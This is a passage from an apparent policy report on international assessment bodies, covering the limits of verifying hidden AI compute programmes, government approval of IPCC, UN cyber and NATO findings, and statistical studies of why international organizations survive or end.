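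No combination of outside evidence can establish that a country has no hidden programme. Daley lists several ways around a limit on computing, including secret clusters and training runs split between firms or countries. Ten ordinary 14-megawatt data centres could share the 140-megawatt run described above without any of them standing out, although coordinating them would slow the work. As with tunnels at a nuclear test site, finding nothing is strong evidence only if a real programme would almost always leave detectable traces. A body could still report that it had found no unexplained site above a certain size in the places it had searched. Daley adds that a discovery comes too late to serve as a warning if somebody has already trained and copied the model.

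| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a body without inspection rights make it? |
|---|---|---|
| **State of knowledge:** what researchers know and dispute | Published studies and system cards, reviewed by independent experts | Yes, though companies' unpublished results may be ahead of it |
| **Demonstrated capability:** a named model can do a named task | At least one documented success, with the test conditions and scoring rule | Yes, as a lower bound; for an unreleased model, only if the developer allows a test |
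| **Trend:** abilities on a type of task are growing at a certain rate | The same tests and limits applied to many models over time, with tasks hard enough for the newest | Yes for the past, with a range; any extension into the future is a forecast |
| **Comparison between countries:** one is ahead of another | Equal access to the best models in both, including unreleased ones | Only for released models; estimates of computing capacity give a rough supplement |
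| **Absence of a hidden programme:** a country is not secretly developing a certain capability | A complete account of chips and their use, with a way to check sites and records | No; it can report only what it searched and did not find |

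## Who approves the findings: experts, governments and the consensus rule

Governments that can block a report before publication can also influence it much earlier, by setting the questions and choosing the experts. How much one government can do alone depends on the procedure.

### How a finding about income left a climate summary

Greenhouse gas emissions tend to rise with national income. In April 2014, scientists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wanted to show this in a summary for governments, using graphs that sorted countries into four income groups. The finding had already passed through most of the panel's procedure for preparing reports, and governments take part in almost every stage of that procedure (IPCC 2013).

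Governments first decide whether they want a report and agree on its outline. De Pryck recounts in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed even the words "fossil fuel" in an outline, sometimes because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, but a bureau of experts makes the final choice and may pick people nobody nominated. Governments elect the bureau, so they have some influence over the choice, but the rules give no single government a veto.

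IPCC authors write a draft, outside experts comment on it, and then governments and experts comment on a revised version. Authors may reject a comment, but the IPCC later publishes the comment with their reply. De Pryck adds that authors use the comments to predict which statements will cause trouble, and that this can lead them to censor themselves.

Governments "accept" the report's long chapters as a whole, and the authors remain responsible for the contents. They "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line, discussing each sentence until no delegate objects. The authors sit on the podium and judge whether each proposed change agrees with the chapters. The panel could hardly overrule them without severe criticism, so delegates find it much harder to insert a false statement than to remove a true one. Under the rules, the panel can also record a disagreement in the summary,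 for example in a footnote, but governments seldom want to be named there.

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the 2014 summary, and a separate group spent three days on graphs that grouped countries by income. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records both sides' arguments. The experts who drafted the summary said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that grouping countries by region would hide how little the poorest ones emit. Several developing countries replied that the income groups came from the World Bank and ignored history. They also expected other governments to use the graphs in the negotiations on a new climate treaty.

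One of their objections had scientific merit. The authors had sorted countries by income at a single date, which can distort a trend. For example, two poor countries might have equal emissions until one industrializes and doubles its emissions, while the other's stay flat. Sorting them by final income would show rising emissions in a middle-income group and flat emissions in a low-income group, although both countries started out poor.

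The authors offered to keep roughly the same groups but to drop the word "income" except in a footnote on method. The objectors refused, which suggests they disliked the comparison more than the label. The session's co-chair, the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, then proposed deleting the graphs, and the delegates agreed. They removed four graphs, three by income and one by region, along with the related text and the references to the chapters that contained the data. The chapters kept the income groups, but Saudi Arabia and several other countries recorded their "substantial disagreement" with them.

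Participants described the dispute differently. David Victor, one of the authors, told National Geographic (2014) that the objectors included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The philosopher John Broome, another author, wrote that officials had "mutilated" the summary. King, in *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, reports Broome's accusation that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia was trying to hide its members' growing emissions. Carbon Brief quotes the economist Robert Stavins complaining that governments rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions.

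Developing countries said that the graphs would distract from rich countries' responsibility for most past emissions. Rich countries removed a passage on the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that they would have to pay poorer countries, according to press reports collected by Common Dreams (2014). Stavins's explanation fits the evidence better than Broome's, since governments on both sides cut material that might have weakened their position in the treaty talks.

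### Does approval help or harm credibility?

Critics of line-by-line approval say it weakens the text. In Berlin, a draft sentence reported studies in which ending fossil fuel subsidies everywhere brought "significant" cuts in emissions at "negative social cost", meaning society as a whole would gain. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela wanted to delete it. The sentence stayed in, but without the word "significant" or the claim that society would gain.

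However, some objections improve a summary. Saudi Arabia also opposed a sentence that attributed about 75 per cent of the recent growth in emissions to energy supply and industry. The approved version gave 47 per cent for energy supply, 30 for industry, 11 for transport and 3 for buildings, which was more precise and no more favourable to oil producers. Mach and colleagues (2016) studied eight IPCC summaries and found that all of them grew during government review and approval. Those from the 2007 assessment grew from an average of 5,572 words to 7,270, or 30 per cent. Governments clearly do more than delete text, although a longer summary is not necessarily franker, because they often add qualifications.

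When governments delete findings, it becomes harder to interpret what a summary leaves out. Suppose a draft contains 80 sound findings and 20 weak ones. If scientists remove the weak ones, readers can assume that any missing finding was weak. If governments then remove ten sound ones, a third of the missing findings are sound, and readers cannot tell which. However, even the governments with the most reason to dispute the remaining findings let them through.

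Defenders of government approval say that it commits governments to the text they approve. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha argue in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that approval gives governments a stake in the summary, and that shielding scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy. A government that has agreed to every sentence should find it awkward to deny the science in treaty negotiations.

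Experience supports this only in part. In 2018 the United States joined in approving a summary on global warming of 1.5°C, but had the meeting's report state that it did not endorse all the findings. Later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the 1.5°C report. Approval had committed them to very little. But De Pryck explains that they feared others would use the report to demand tougher action, so they evidently thought endorsement would have some effect. Campaigners have also begun to use approved summaries as evidence in court.

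Hundreds of scientists write the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook*, and governments had agreed on a summary of every edition since 1997. In October 2025 they could not agree, leaving the report without an approved summary, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. One of the scientists said the United States had stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference to reject most of the report, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates 'Hijack the Process', Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*. SDG News names Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran as the other opponents.

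The programme published the full report anyway. In December, according to IISD, delegates to the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on how to mention the report and left it out of their decision on the programme's strategy. The omission may have been easier because there was no approved summary, but governments hostile to the report might have opposed mentioning it even if they had approved one.

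Approval therefore seems to make findings somewhat harder to deny, but it does the most damage to findings that affect ongoing negotiations. This is a serious problem for a body that assesses weapons or military technology. The deleted climate graphs only grouped countries, whereas a report on military capabilities would often have to name them, so line-by-line approval would probably remove much of what readers most wanted to know.

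### One refusal and no report

The UN's groups of governmental experts on information security study threats in cyberspace and the rules that states should follow there. The General Assembly sets a group's mandate and the Secretary-General appoints its members. The group that began work in 2016 had experts from 25 states, according to the United Nations. They were mostly officials who spoke for their governments. The text they negotiated was not based on a scientific report, so they would have nothing of substance to publish if they failed to agree.

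The group's mandate included how international law applies to states' use of information technology. Its draft added three points to what an earlier group agreed in 2015: a state's right to respond to another state's unlawful acts, its right to self-defence, and the law of armed conflict. The talks collapsed on 23 June 2017. Cuba had rejected the text, and reportedly so had Russia and China, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*. CCDCOE's *Back to Square One* reports that Cuba's representative feared the text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

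The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* gives two explanations for the failure. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the report until Cuba refused at the last moment. In the other, their positions were too far apart for the talks to succeed. The American expert, Michele Markoff, supports the second explanation in *Explanation of Position* (2017), where she said that the draft fell short of the group's mandate. IT World Canada also quotes her as saying that publishing a report without a clear position on the disputed law would be a "potentially destabilizing signal". A text vague enough for Cuba would probably not have satisfied the United States, so Cuba's veto may have mattered less than it seemed.

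A new group of 25 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a report in May 2021. The report noted that the law of armed conflict applies only in armed conflict, called for more study of how it applies, and said that mentioning this law did not encourage war. It referred to self-defence only indirectly, as a right to take measures that the UN Charter recognizes. Members could explain their own legal views in a separate official collection, and 15 did so, which let the group publish a common text despite its disagreements.

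Cuba did not belong to the 2021 group, which shows how the choice of experts can decide who holds a veto. But its absence can't fully explain the group's agreement, because Russia and China were members, and a parallel working group open to every UN member, including Cuba, had adopted its own report two months earlier. The softer wording probably mattered more. In July 2025, a successor to the open working group adopted a final report by consensus that prepared the way for a permanent forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025).

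Consensus becomes harder as a group grows. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing a text, a group of 25 would fail to reach consensus 22 per cent of the time and a body of 195 would fail 86 per cent of the time. Governments do not decide independently, since allies tend to object together, but a large body still needs some way to set a disputed passage aside. The climate panel can delete a graph and publish the rest. The cyber experts of 2017 had less room to do this because the disputed law was central to their mandate.

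### NATO leaves out the member under review

NATO also usually decides by consensus. Its handbook chapter *Policy and Decision-Making* explains that the principle applies at every level of the organization. Michel (2024) concludes in *NATO decision-making* that the rule slows some decisions but has no realistic alternative. However, the alliance makes an exception when it reviews a member's armed forces.

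Every two years, each ally completes a survey about its forces, plans and spending, and NATO's staff write a detailed analysis of that country and a shorter overview. The other allies then examine these documents with that country under a rule that NATO calls "consensus minus one". NATO (2025) defines this to mean that an ally cannot veto an otherwise unanimous decision on its own capability targets, which are the forces and equipment NATO asks it to provide. NATO takes the same approach when it reviews each ally's progress.

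Under this rule, a government cannot block criticism of itself without help, but the other 31 allies must all agree, so it needs only one of them to object. The approved overviews then go into a report on the whole alliance, which needs the agreement of the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat. NATO describes the exception to consensus only for the earlier examinations, so an ally could in principle still object in the Council, but it would have to hold up the report on every country to suppress a few pages about itself.

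Allies probably accept this treatment because they want one another to be strong. After an unfavourable review, a government may be asked to buy more air defences, for example, but it is not accused of breaking a treaty. The staff can also be franker because they write their detailed analysis for the allies, not the public. Rival states would have more to lose from such a review, and each would be more likely to have a friend willing to object on its behalf. Other designs weaken the veto further. The OSCE lets a group of members send out experts without general consent, and some proposals for an AI panel would let the panel vote.

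In *Why NATO's Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, Lapsley and Vandier (2025), two senior NATO officials, expect the latest targets to shape national defence policies for two decades. Their forecast calls for caution because they help to run the process and because earlier reviews had limited effect. In 2014, after many years of such reviews, only three allies met NATO's guideline of spending 2 per cent of economic output on defence. Governments can still fail to act on criticism that the rule prevents them from blocking.

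| | Climate panel | UN cyber groups | NATO review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes** | Scientists | Government experts | NATO staff |
| **What one member can stop** | A passage in the summary | The whole report | Not, by itself, the findings about its own forces |
| **Speed** | Five to seven years for a full assessment | One to two years | Every two years |
| **Candour** | Greater in the chapters than in the summary | Limited to what every government accepts | Considerable, but mainly among allies |
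| **Later use** | Treaty talks, national policy and court cases | A basis for further talks on rules | National defence plans |

Government approval adds little to the time the climate panel takes to produce a report. An approval session usually lasts about a week, while writing and several rounds of review take years. Still, a body that doesn't need approval can move much faster. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes an international report on AI safety whose chair had full editorial control. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 and had an interim version by May 2024. Ireland's representative found the tone too negative, and the report included this dissent rather than changing its conclusions.

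Pouget and colleagues also describe a UN committee on atomic radiation whose members' governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve the reports. The General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions, which gives them some political standing without line-by-line negotiation. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions.

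### Why the authors' names matter more without inspectors

Inspectors take samples that even a government that distrusts them has to explain. A body without inspectors works mostly from material that others can also read. It adds a judgement about which evidence to trust and what follows from it, but a reader who distrusts its authors has little reason to accept that judgement.

One mistake in the climate panel's 2007 report damaged trust in the panel. The report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, based on a source that had not been peer reviewed. The error was in a chapter, not the summary, but it contributed to public criticism that led the panel's chair and the UN Secretary-General to ask an outside council of science academies to examine the panel's procedures. The panel then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a process for correcting errors. Governments had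 accepted the chapter without noticing the mistake, and their acceptance did little to protect the panel from criticism once others found it.

Authors with good reputations can also bargain with governments. While approving another climate report in 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and Broome recalled that this made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". They agreed on a text the next day. The threat worked because the governments wanted the scientists' names on the report. The officials in the UN cyber groups had no such leverage because they were negotiating for the governments that had to approve the text.

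## What statistical studies say about the survival of international organizations

A government that cannot change a body's findings can still stop paying its dues, leave, or start a rival organization. Political scientists have counted how many international organizations ended over the past two centuries and looked for features that distinguish them from those that survived.

### How many have ended

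*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts 561 international organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. The count covers organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organization that never formally closed counts as ended if it showed no sign of activity for more than ten years.

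| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It fell out of use | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or became part of one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

(The published figures add up to 217.) In 101 of these cases, another organization took over at least some of the work. If those cases count as survivals, the share that ended falls from 39 per cent to about 20 per cent.

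Later studies separate death from replacement and arrive at similar figures. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) counts 140 deaths among 534 organizations, or 26 per cent. It draws on the Correlates of War data, a widely used academic collection that treats an organization as ended when it has fewer than three members, holds no plenary meeting for ten years or closes its secretariat.

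Researchers can apply such rules to the same case and disagree. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classes the League of Nations as replaced, because the United Nations took over several of its functions in 1946, while Dijkstra and Debre class it as dead. One case makes little difference to results based on hundreds of organizations, but it matters for results about large ones, because very few of those have died.

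The ten-year rule also misses organizations that still meet but achieve little. Julia Gray studied 67 regional economic organizations in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) and found that only about half were functioning, while the rest were dead or dormant. Dormant organizations can revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and resumed in 2012. Under the ten-year rule, it would have counted as dead for part of that time.

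Nobody has made a similar count of dormant bodies in the security field, so the survival rates in this literature are upper limits on the share of organizations that still do their jobs.

### Young, small and concerned with security

The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure understates how long organizations usually last, because most are still alive. A survival model uses the living as well as the dead. At each age it compares the organizations that ended with all those that had lasted as long and carried on. The rate at which organizations of a given age end is the hazard. In the usual version, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, each feature of an organization multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor:

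hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* describes a feature of an organization, for example 1 for a large staff and 0 for a small one. The researcher estimates each coefficient, β, from the data. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of β gives the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means organizations with the feature end at twice the rate of otherwise similar ones, and a ratio of 0.5 means half the rate.

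In every study, an organization's chance of survival is related to its age. Of the 218 organizations that ended, 22 per cent did so within ten years of their founding and 51 per cent within twenty. The risk of ending falls after about thirty years and levels off at about fifty years. Eleven of the 24 organizations founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

Organizations with many members also last longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's coefficient is −0.032 for each member state, so ten extra members go with a hazard of ending that is about 27 per cent lower. She warns that size may partly result from success, since successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them, and her model uses the number of members at the end of an organization's life. Her comparison of organizations before and after the First World War avoids much of this problem because she counted members in 1914.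 Of the 47 organizations that existed then, 16 had ended by 1929. The survivors had averaged 14 members in 1914, and the 16 that ended had averaged seven.

Security organizations also fared worse in the war than technical ones. Both ended, compared with only two of the 19 technical organizations. Across the two centuries, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) puts the risk of ending for security organizations at more than twice that for technical ones. If replacements and mergers count as survival, the risk is almost four times as high. Governments often reorganize technical bodies because they still need the work done, whereas a war or the end of an alliance can remove the reason for having a security body.

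An assessment body could belong in either category. The test-ban organization exists for a security purpose, but its staff work on seismology and computing. The early history of the railways suggests that technical work does little to protect an organization once armies depend on that work. A conference founded in 1882 set common standards so that trains could cross European borders. France and Germany struggled for control of it because railways carried their troops, and it was deadlocked from 1914, though it formally existed until 1938.

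One less solid result is Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimate that European organizations were seven times as likely to end as global ones. Regional organizations nearly always restrict membership by geography, and her model associates that restriction with a much lower risk of ending, so the regional figure alone exaggerates the danger. It is safer to quote the unadjusted rates, which show that 41 per cent of regional organizations ended, against 28 per cent of global ones. The regional coefficients also lose statistical significance when replacements and mergers count as survival. Much of the regional turnover therefore consisted of governments reorganizing their cooperation.

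### Does a large staff keep an organization alive?

The best-known finding in this field concerns the secretariat and comes from Debre and Dijkstra (2020). *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* studied 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014. The sample was drawn at random to represent different regions and policy fields, and prominent bodies such as the UN and NATO were added if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, 16 had been replaced, nine had become part of another organization and 89 survived.

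They called a secretariat large if it had more than 50 permanent staff. Smaller ones mostly arrange meetings, translate documents and give legal advice, while larger ones usually have policy departments too. In the full model for the years since 1945, the coefficient for a large staff is −2.220, which gives a hazard ratio of

e^(−2.220) ≈ 0.11

Organizations with large secretariats die at about a ninth of the rate of similar organizations with small ones. If 2 per cent of organizations with small secretariats died each year, 33 out of 100 would be gone after twenty years, compared with about four out of 100 with large secretariats.

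The direction of this result is more certain than its size, however. The estimate's 95 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 0.59, and at the upper end 21 of the 100 large organizations would die in those twenty years. In the model that goes back to 1815, the coefficient is −1.460 and the ratio is 0.23.

The imprecision arises because only four large organizations in the sample died. Three ended in major upheavals. These were the Rhineland Commission, which administered the Allied occupation of western Germany after the First World War, the League of Nations, and COMECON, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which promoted cooperation on computing, dissolved instead because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was competing with it.

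Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers are for organizations that had failed. In some of these cases they used written descriptions instead, and classed an organization as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Forgotten organizations are more likely to have left poor records, so some large ones that died may have been classed as small. Just two such errors would raise the number of large organizations that died from four to six.

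A declining organization may also shed staff before it closes, which would make small size a symptom of decline. Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that nearly all organizations stayed on the same side of the 50-person line. Only two had clearly shrunk, so late staff cuts probably don't explain the whole result.

Governments' preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation. Governments give more staff to organizations they value and are less likely to abolish them. Suppose governments value 100 organizations and don't value another 100. Eighty of the valued ones have large staffs, but only 20 of the others do. Suppose also that staff make no difference to survival, and that 5 per cent of the valued organizations die and 45 per cent of the others, whatever their size. Thirteen of the 100 organizations with large staffs would still die, compared with 37 of the 100 with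 small ones. Anyone who compared only staff and survival would wrongly conclude that hiring people cuts the death rate by almost two-thirds.

Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and claim only to have found a relationship. Case histories offer some evidence that staff can help an organization survive. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other governments and kept working. In *The Survival of International Organizations* (2025), Dijkstra, Laura von Allwörden, Leonard Schütte and Giuseppe Zaccaria use case studies to examine how leaders and officials respond to threats to their organization's existence. They argue that officials can affect the outcome if they have the capacity to plan a response and find allies for it. Cases like these show what staff did, but they tend to come from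 prominent organizations, which have the most staff and allies.

Dijkstra and Debre's 2022 article defines importance more broadly, as having a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff. About 10 per cent of the organizations that met this definition died, compared with 33 per cent of the others. This agrees with the finding on secretariats but does not confirm it independently, since staff size is part of the definition and the data overlap. The article also describes the International Refugee Organization, which was large in its day but closed when governments thought its main job was done. Its members regarded the money they had spent on it as a sunk cost.

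The 50-person line is close to the middle of the sample, which ranges from organizations with no staff to the European Union with 43,000, and nothing in these studies suggests that crossing it makes a body safe. A government that creates an assessment body with 60 officials but has no use for its reports would be copying the size of successful organizations without the reason for their success.

### Disagreement, voting rules and war

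Debre and Dijkstra found that organizations were more likely to be replaced, but no more likely to die, when their members' positions differed widely or their institutions were weak. They estimated members' positions from their votes in the UN General Assembly. By strong institutions they mean arrangements such as dispute settlement or enforcement, which governments take a long time to negotiate and are reluctant to renegotiate.

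| Feature | Outcome | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | Death | −2.220 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
| More than 50 staff | Replacement | 0.970 | 2.6 | 0.5 to 13 |
| Medium or strong institutions | Replacement | −1.684 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.86 |
| Members' positions 0.1 further apart | Replacement | 0.177 | 1.2 | 1.03 to 1.4 |
| Flexible founding treaty | Death | 0.121 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
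| Militarized dispute between members | Death | −0.054 | 0.95 | 0.3 to 2.7 |

All the figures come from the full model for 1945 to 2014, and the ranges follow from its standard errors. If a range includes 1, the data do not show whether the feature raises or lowers the risk.

Only 16 organizations in the sample were replaced, so the results for replacement are fragile. The effect of disagreement disappears when Debre and Dijkstra measure it by the number of world regions among the members. That measure is crude, however, since countries can disagree with their neighbours and agree with distant allies. Organizations with large staffs were not visibly less likely to be replaced, perhaps because officials can often move to the successor.

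Debre and Dijkstra expected organizations to be more likely to survive if their treaties let members withdraw, amend the text or adapt the organization's mandate, but found no significant effect. One reason may be that the treaties differ so little. Only about a quarter of the organizations lack an amendment procedure or rules on withdrawal, which leaves few cases for comparison.

Voting rules do seem to matter, but their effect changes with age. In the full model that tests each kind of flexibility separately, the hazard ratio for organizations that allow majority votes, compared with those that require consensus, is

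e^(6.00 − 2.38 × ln *t*)

where *t* is the organization's age in years and *ln* is the natural logarithm. At five years the ratio is about 9, so majority voting goes with a much higher risk of death. The two kinds of organization are level at about 12 years, and by 30 years the ratio has fallen to 0.12. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable coalitions form over time and then prevent deadlock. Another possibility is that governments which lose early votes abandon an organization before they have much invested in it. Only 12 of the 60 organizations with majority voting died, after 15 years on average, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, the pattern gives the founders of a new body a reason to be careful about outvoting important members in its first years.

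The study found that disputes between members had no significant effect on an organization's survival, but its estimate is compatible with a dispute cutting the risk of death by two-thirds or more than doubling it. The study therefore has not shown that organizations are safe from their members' quarrels. It also measures disputes by whether members used force against one another in a given year, whereas most disputes in assessment bodies involve accusations, blocked reports or unpaid dues.

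Many organizations do end around major wars. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 25 per cent of existing organizations ended in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The share rose again to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In their longer model, which runs from 1815 to 2014 and covers both world wars, Debre and Dijkstra still found no significant effect of armed disputes between members, but the range of their estimate allows for almost a doubling of the risk. They accept that such upheavals end organizations but argue that those with small secretariats are far more vulnerable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article supports this argument with the finding that new organizations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most likely to succumb to a shock.

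### When members leave

In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the international commissions that managed shipping on several European rivers. The commissions for the Elbe and the Oder were never formally dissolved but did not meet again, while the commission for the Rhine still exists.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, looked for a general pattern. They collected data on withdrawals from 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014, and could include 485 of these in their main models. They date a withdrawal from its announcement, since other members start to react then, and estimate the risk of death in the following year. An organization that merges or gains a successor does not count as dead.

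Most withdrawals have no detectable effect on an organization's survival. The coefficient for a withdrawal by any member is 0.455, a hazard ratio of 1.6, but the range is 0.4 to 6.4. The number of members leaving makes no significant difference either. A typical exit removes a small share of the membership, and the departing government is often the one that disagreed with the rest. Only 7 per cent of the organizations that died had earlier lost a member through withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that 40 per cent of withdrawing states came back.

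The results change when withdrawals are separated by who left. A founding member's withdrawal has a coefficient of 1.664, which means the organization's hazard of dying is about 5.3 times as high, with a range from 1.4 to 20. The withdrawal of an economically powerful member, defined as one whose economy is among the three largest in the organization or in the top fifth, has a coefficient of −36.989. Taken literally, this means that the organization's chance of dying falls to practically zero.

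No real event reduces an organization's risk of death to zero. A Cox model produces such an extreme estimate when one of the groups it compares has no deaths, so probably no organization in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its departure. That is informative, but deaths are rare in any single year, and an organization that has lost its main donor may take several years to close. The results for founders and for powerful members both lose statistical significance when von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date withdrawals from the year they took effect.

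The longer record is still fairly encouraging. Of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five died. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the 12 died, but their table includes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which ended in 1990. They attribute its death to falling tin prices. Withdrawal more clearly damaged the bauxite producers' association. After Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991, the association lost money and influence until it dissolved.

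The remaining members can adapt to a withdrawal if they still want the organization. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the mid-1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reorganized. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. The agency survived, but the United States did not return. Across all organizations, those that a member left without returning were more likely to die, though the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

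### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A new test of these findings began in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, which it did a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Of the 66, 31 were connected to the UN.

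The statistical results lead to conflicting predictions about these exits. The United States is economically powerful, which should help an organization survive its exit, but it was also a founding member of many organizations, which should endanger them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated the two effects in separate models, so their study does not show which is stronger when a country is both powerful and a founder.

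So far the World Health Organization has shrunk but not collapsed. It lost its largest donor, cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth and reduced its staff. The other members agreed in May 2025 to raise their fixed dues by 20 per cent. Their reaction resembles what happened at the industrial development agency thirty years earlier.

The same may not happen everywhere. The earlier American exits were spread over nine decades, so other governments could usually deal with them one at a time. In 2026 the same few donors face requests from dozens of bodies at once, and a small body is easier to neglect than the World Health Organization. Counts of defunct organizations will also be slow to show any damage. If a body held its last meeting in 2026 and nobody dissolved it, it would not count as dead under the ten-year rule until 2036.

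### Where assessment bodies fit

In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, had 42 members but a secretariat of only 13 staff. In their model, organizations with secretariats that small cease to exist about nine times as fast as those with larger ones. The test-ban organization, with 325 staff, would be well inside the safer group.

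Most of the other organizations in the data do different work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's security category combines military alliances with disarmament organizations, and an alliance can end because its enemy has disappeared. None of the studies accounts for whether an organization may inspect its members, so nobody has estimated how inspection powers affect survival. The coefficient for security organizations is mainly a warning that bodies in this field depend on political conditions that can change quickly.

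Many assessment bodies are missing from the data. The Biological Weapons Convention has four support officials but no organization of its own. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni leaves out bodies created by other international organizations, which would exclude the climate panel and the UN's scientific panel on AI. The South American Defence Council would not count separately either, because it belonged to a larger regional organization.

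Research on these missing groups is thinner, and its findings are mixed. Cheryl Shanks, Harold Jacobson and Jeffrey Kaplan compared organizations between 1981 and 1992 and found that those created by other organizations died at a significantly higher rate than those founded directly by states. Governments can create such a body without negotiating a new treaty, so they may also find it easier to give up. But Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal, who study informal groups of governments with no permanent secretariat, describe them as "remarkably durable". An informal group costs its members little and has no staff to dismiss, so governments have little reason to close it even after they stop using it.

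## The South American Defence Council: from shared spending figures to collapse

The South American Defence Council was part of the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR), which all twelve independent states on the continent had joined. Its members agreed on a definition of defence spending and published ten years of figures based on it. The council stopped working in 2018, when UNASUR split over Venezuela and the choice of a new secretary general.

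### A raid across a border

In March 2008 Colombian forces attacked a camp of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, at Angostura in Ecuador. They killed 22 people, including Raúl Reyes, the group's second in command. Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations, and Venezuela moved troops to its border with Colombia. Most South American governments wanted the Organization of American States (OAS) to condemn the raid, but the United States, also a member, disagreed. Governments in the region blamed this disagreement for the organization's slow response, according to *As medidas de confiança no Conselho de Defesa Sul-americano (CDS)* (Saint-Pierre and Palacios Junior, 2014).

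Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and his defence minister, Nelson Jobim, then proposed a council in which South Americans could deal with such crises without outside powers. Presidents signed UNASUR's founding treaty in May 2008 and created the defence council in December. The raid hastened the council's creation, but the idea was older. An official chronicle, *El Consejo de Defensa Suramericano de la UNASUR* (2009), lists a 2006 meeting of the region's defence ministers in Colombia among the council's origins.

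Governments also had less idealistic motives. Torregrosa Román, in *El Consejo Suramericano de Defensa*, mentions arms purchases in the region, quarrels between neighbours, the protection of minerals and energy, and Brazil's desire for international prestige. Brazil also wanted customers for its arms industry. In 2014 the rest of South America bought almost 62 per cent of Brazil's defence exports (Costa Vaz, Fuccille and Pereira Rezende, *UNASUR, Brazil, and the South American defence cooperation*, 2017).

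Governments with such different aims could all join because the council committed them to very little. Jobim ruled out a South American NATO. Defence ministers met once a year and their deputies every six months, under a rotating presidency. They decided by consensus, and *From regional security to political vacuum* (Rodrigues and Santos, 2020) notes that even these decisions were not legally binding. Colombia, a close ally of the United States, could therefore join alongside Venezuela without fear of being outvoted.

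The Centre for Strategic Defence Studies, which opened in Buenos Aires in May 2011, was responsible for the council's permanent research. Argentina had proposed the centre and promised to pay its basic running costs, while the other members were to contribute to the budget. Under the proposal, defence ministers would appoint a mix of civilian and military staff. The centre's director, Alfredo Forti, was a senior official in Argentina's defence ministry.

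Argentina and Brazil also drafted the centre's statute. Rodrigues and Santos report that one of their aims was to avoid presenting it as a monitoring body. The centre was to write for the members' governments, stay out of policing matters and take up subjects at the request of the deputy ministers. It could collect and analyse declarations, but its members had not asked it to check whether they were true.

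### Agreeing on what to count

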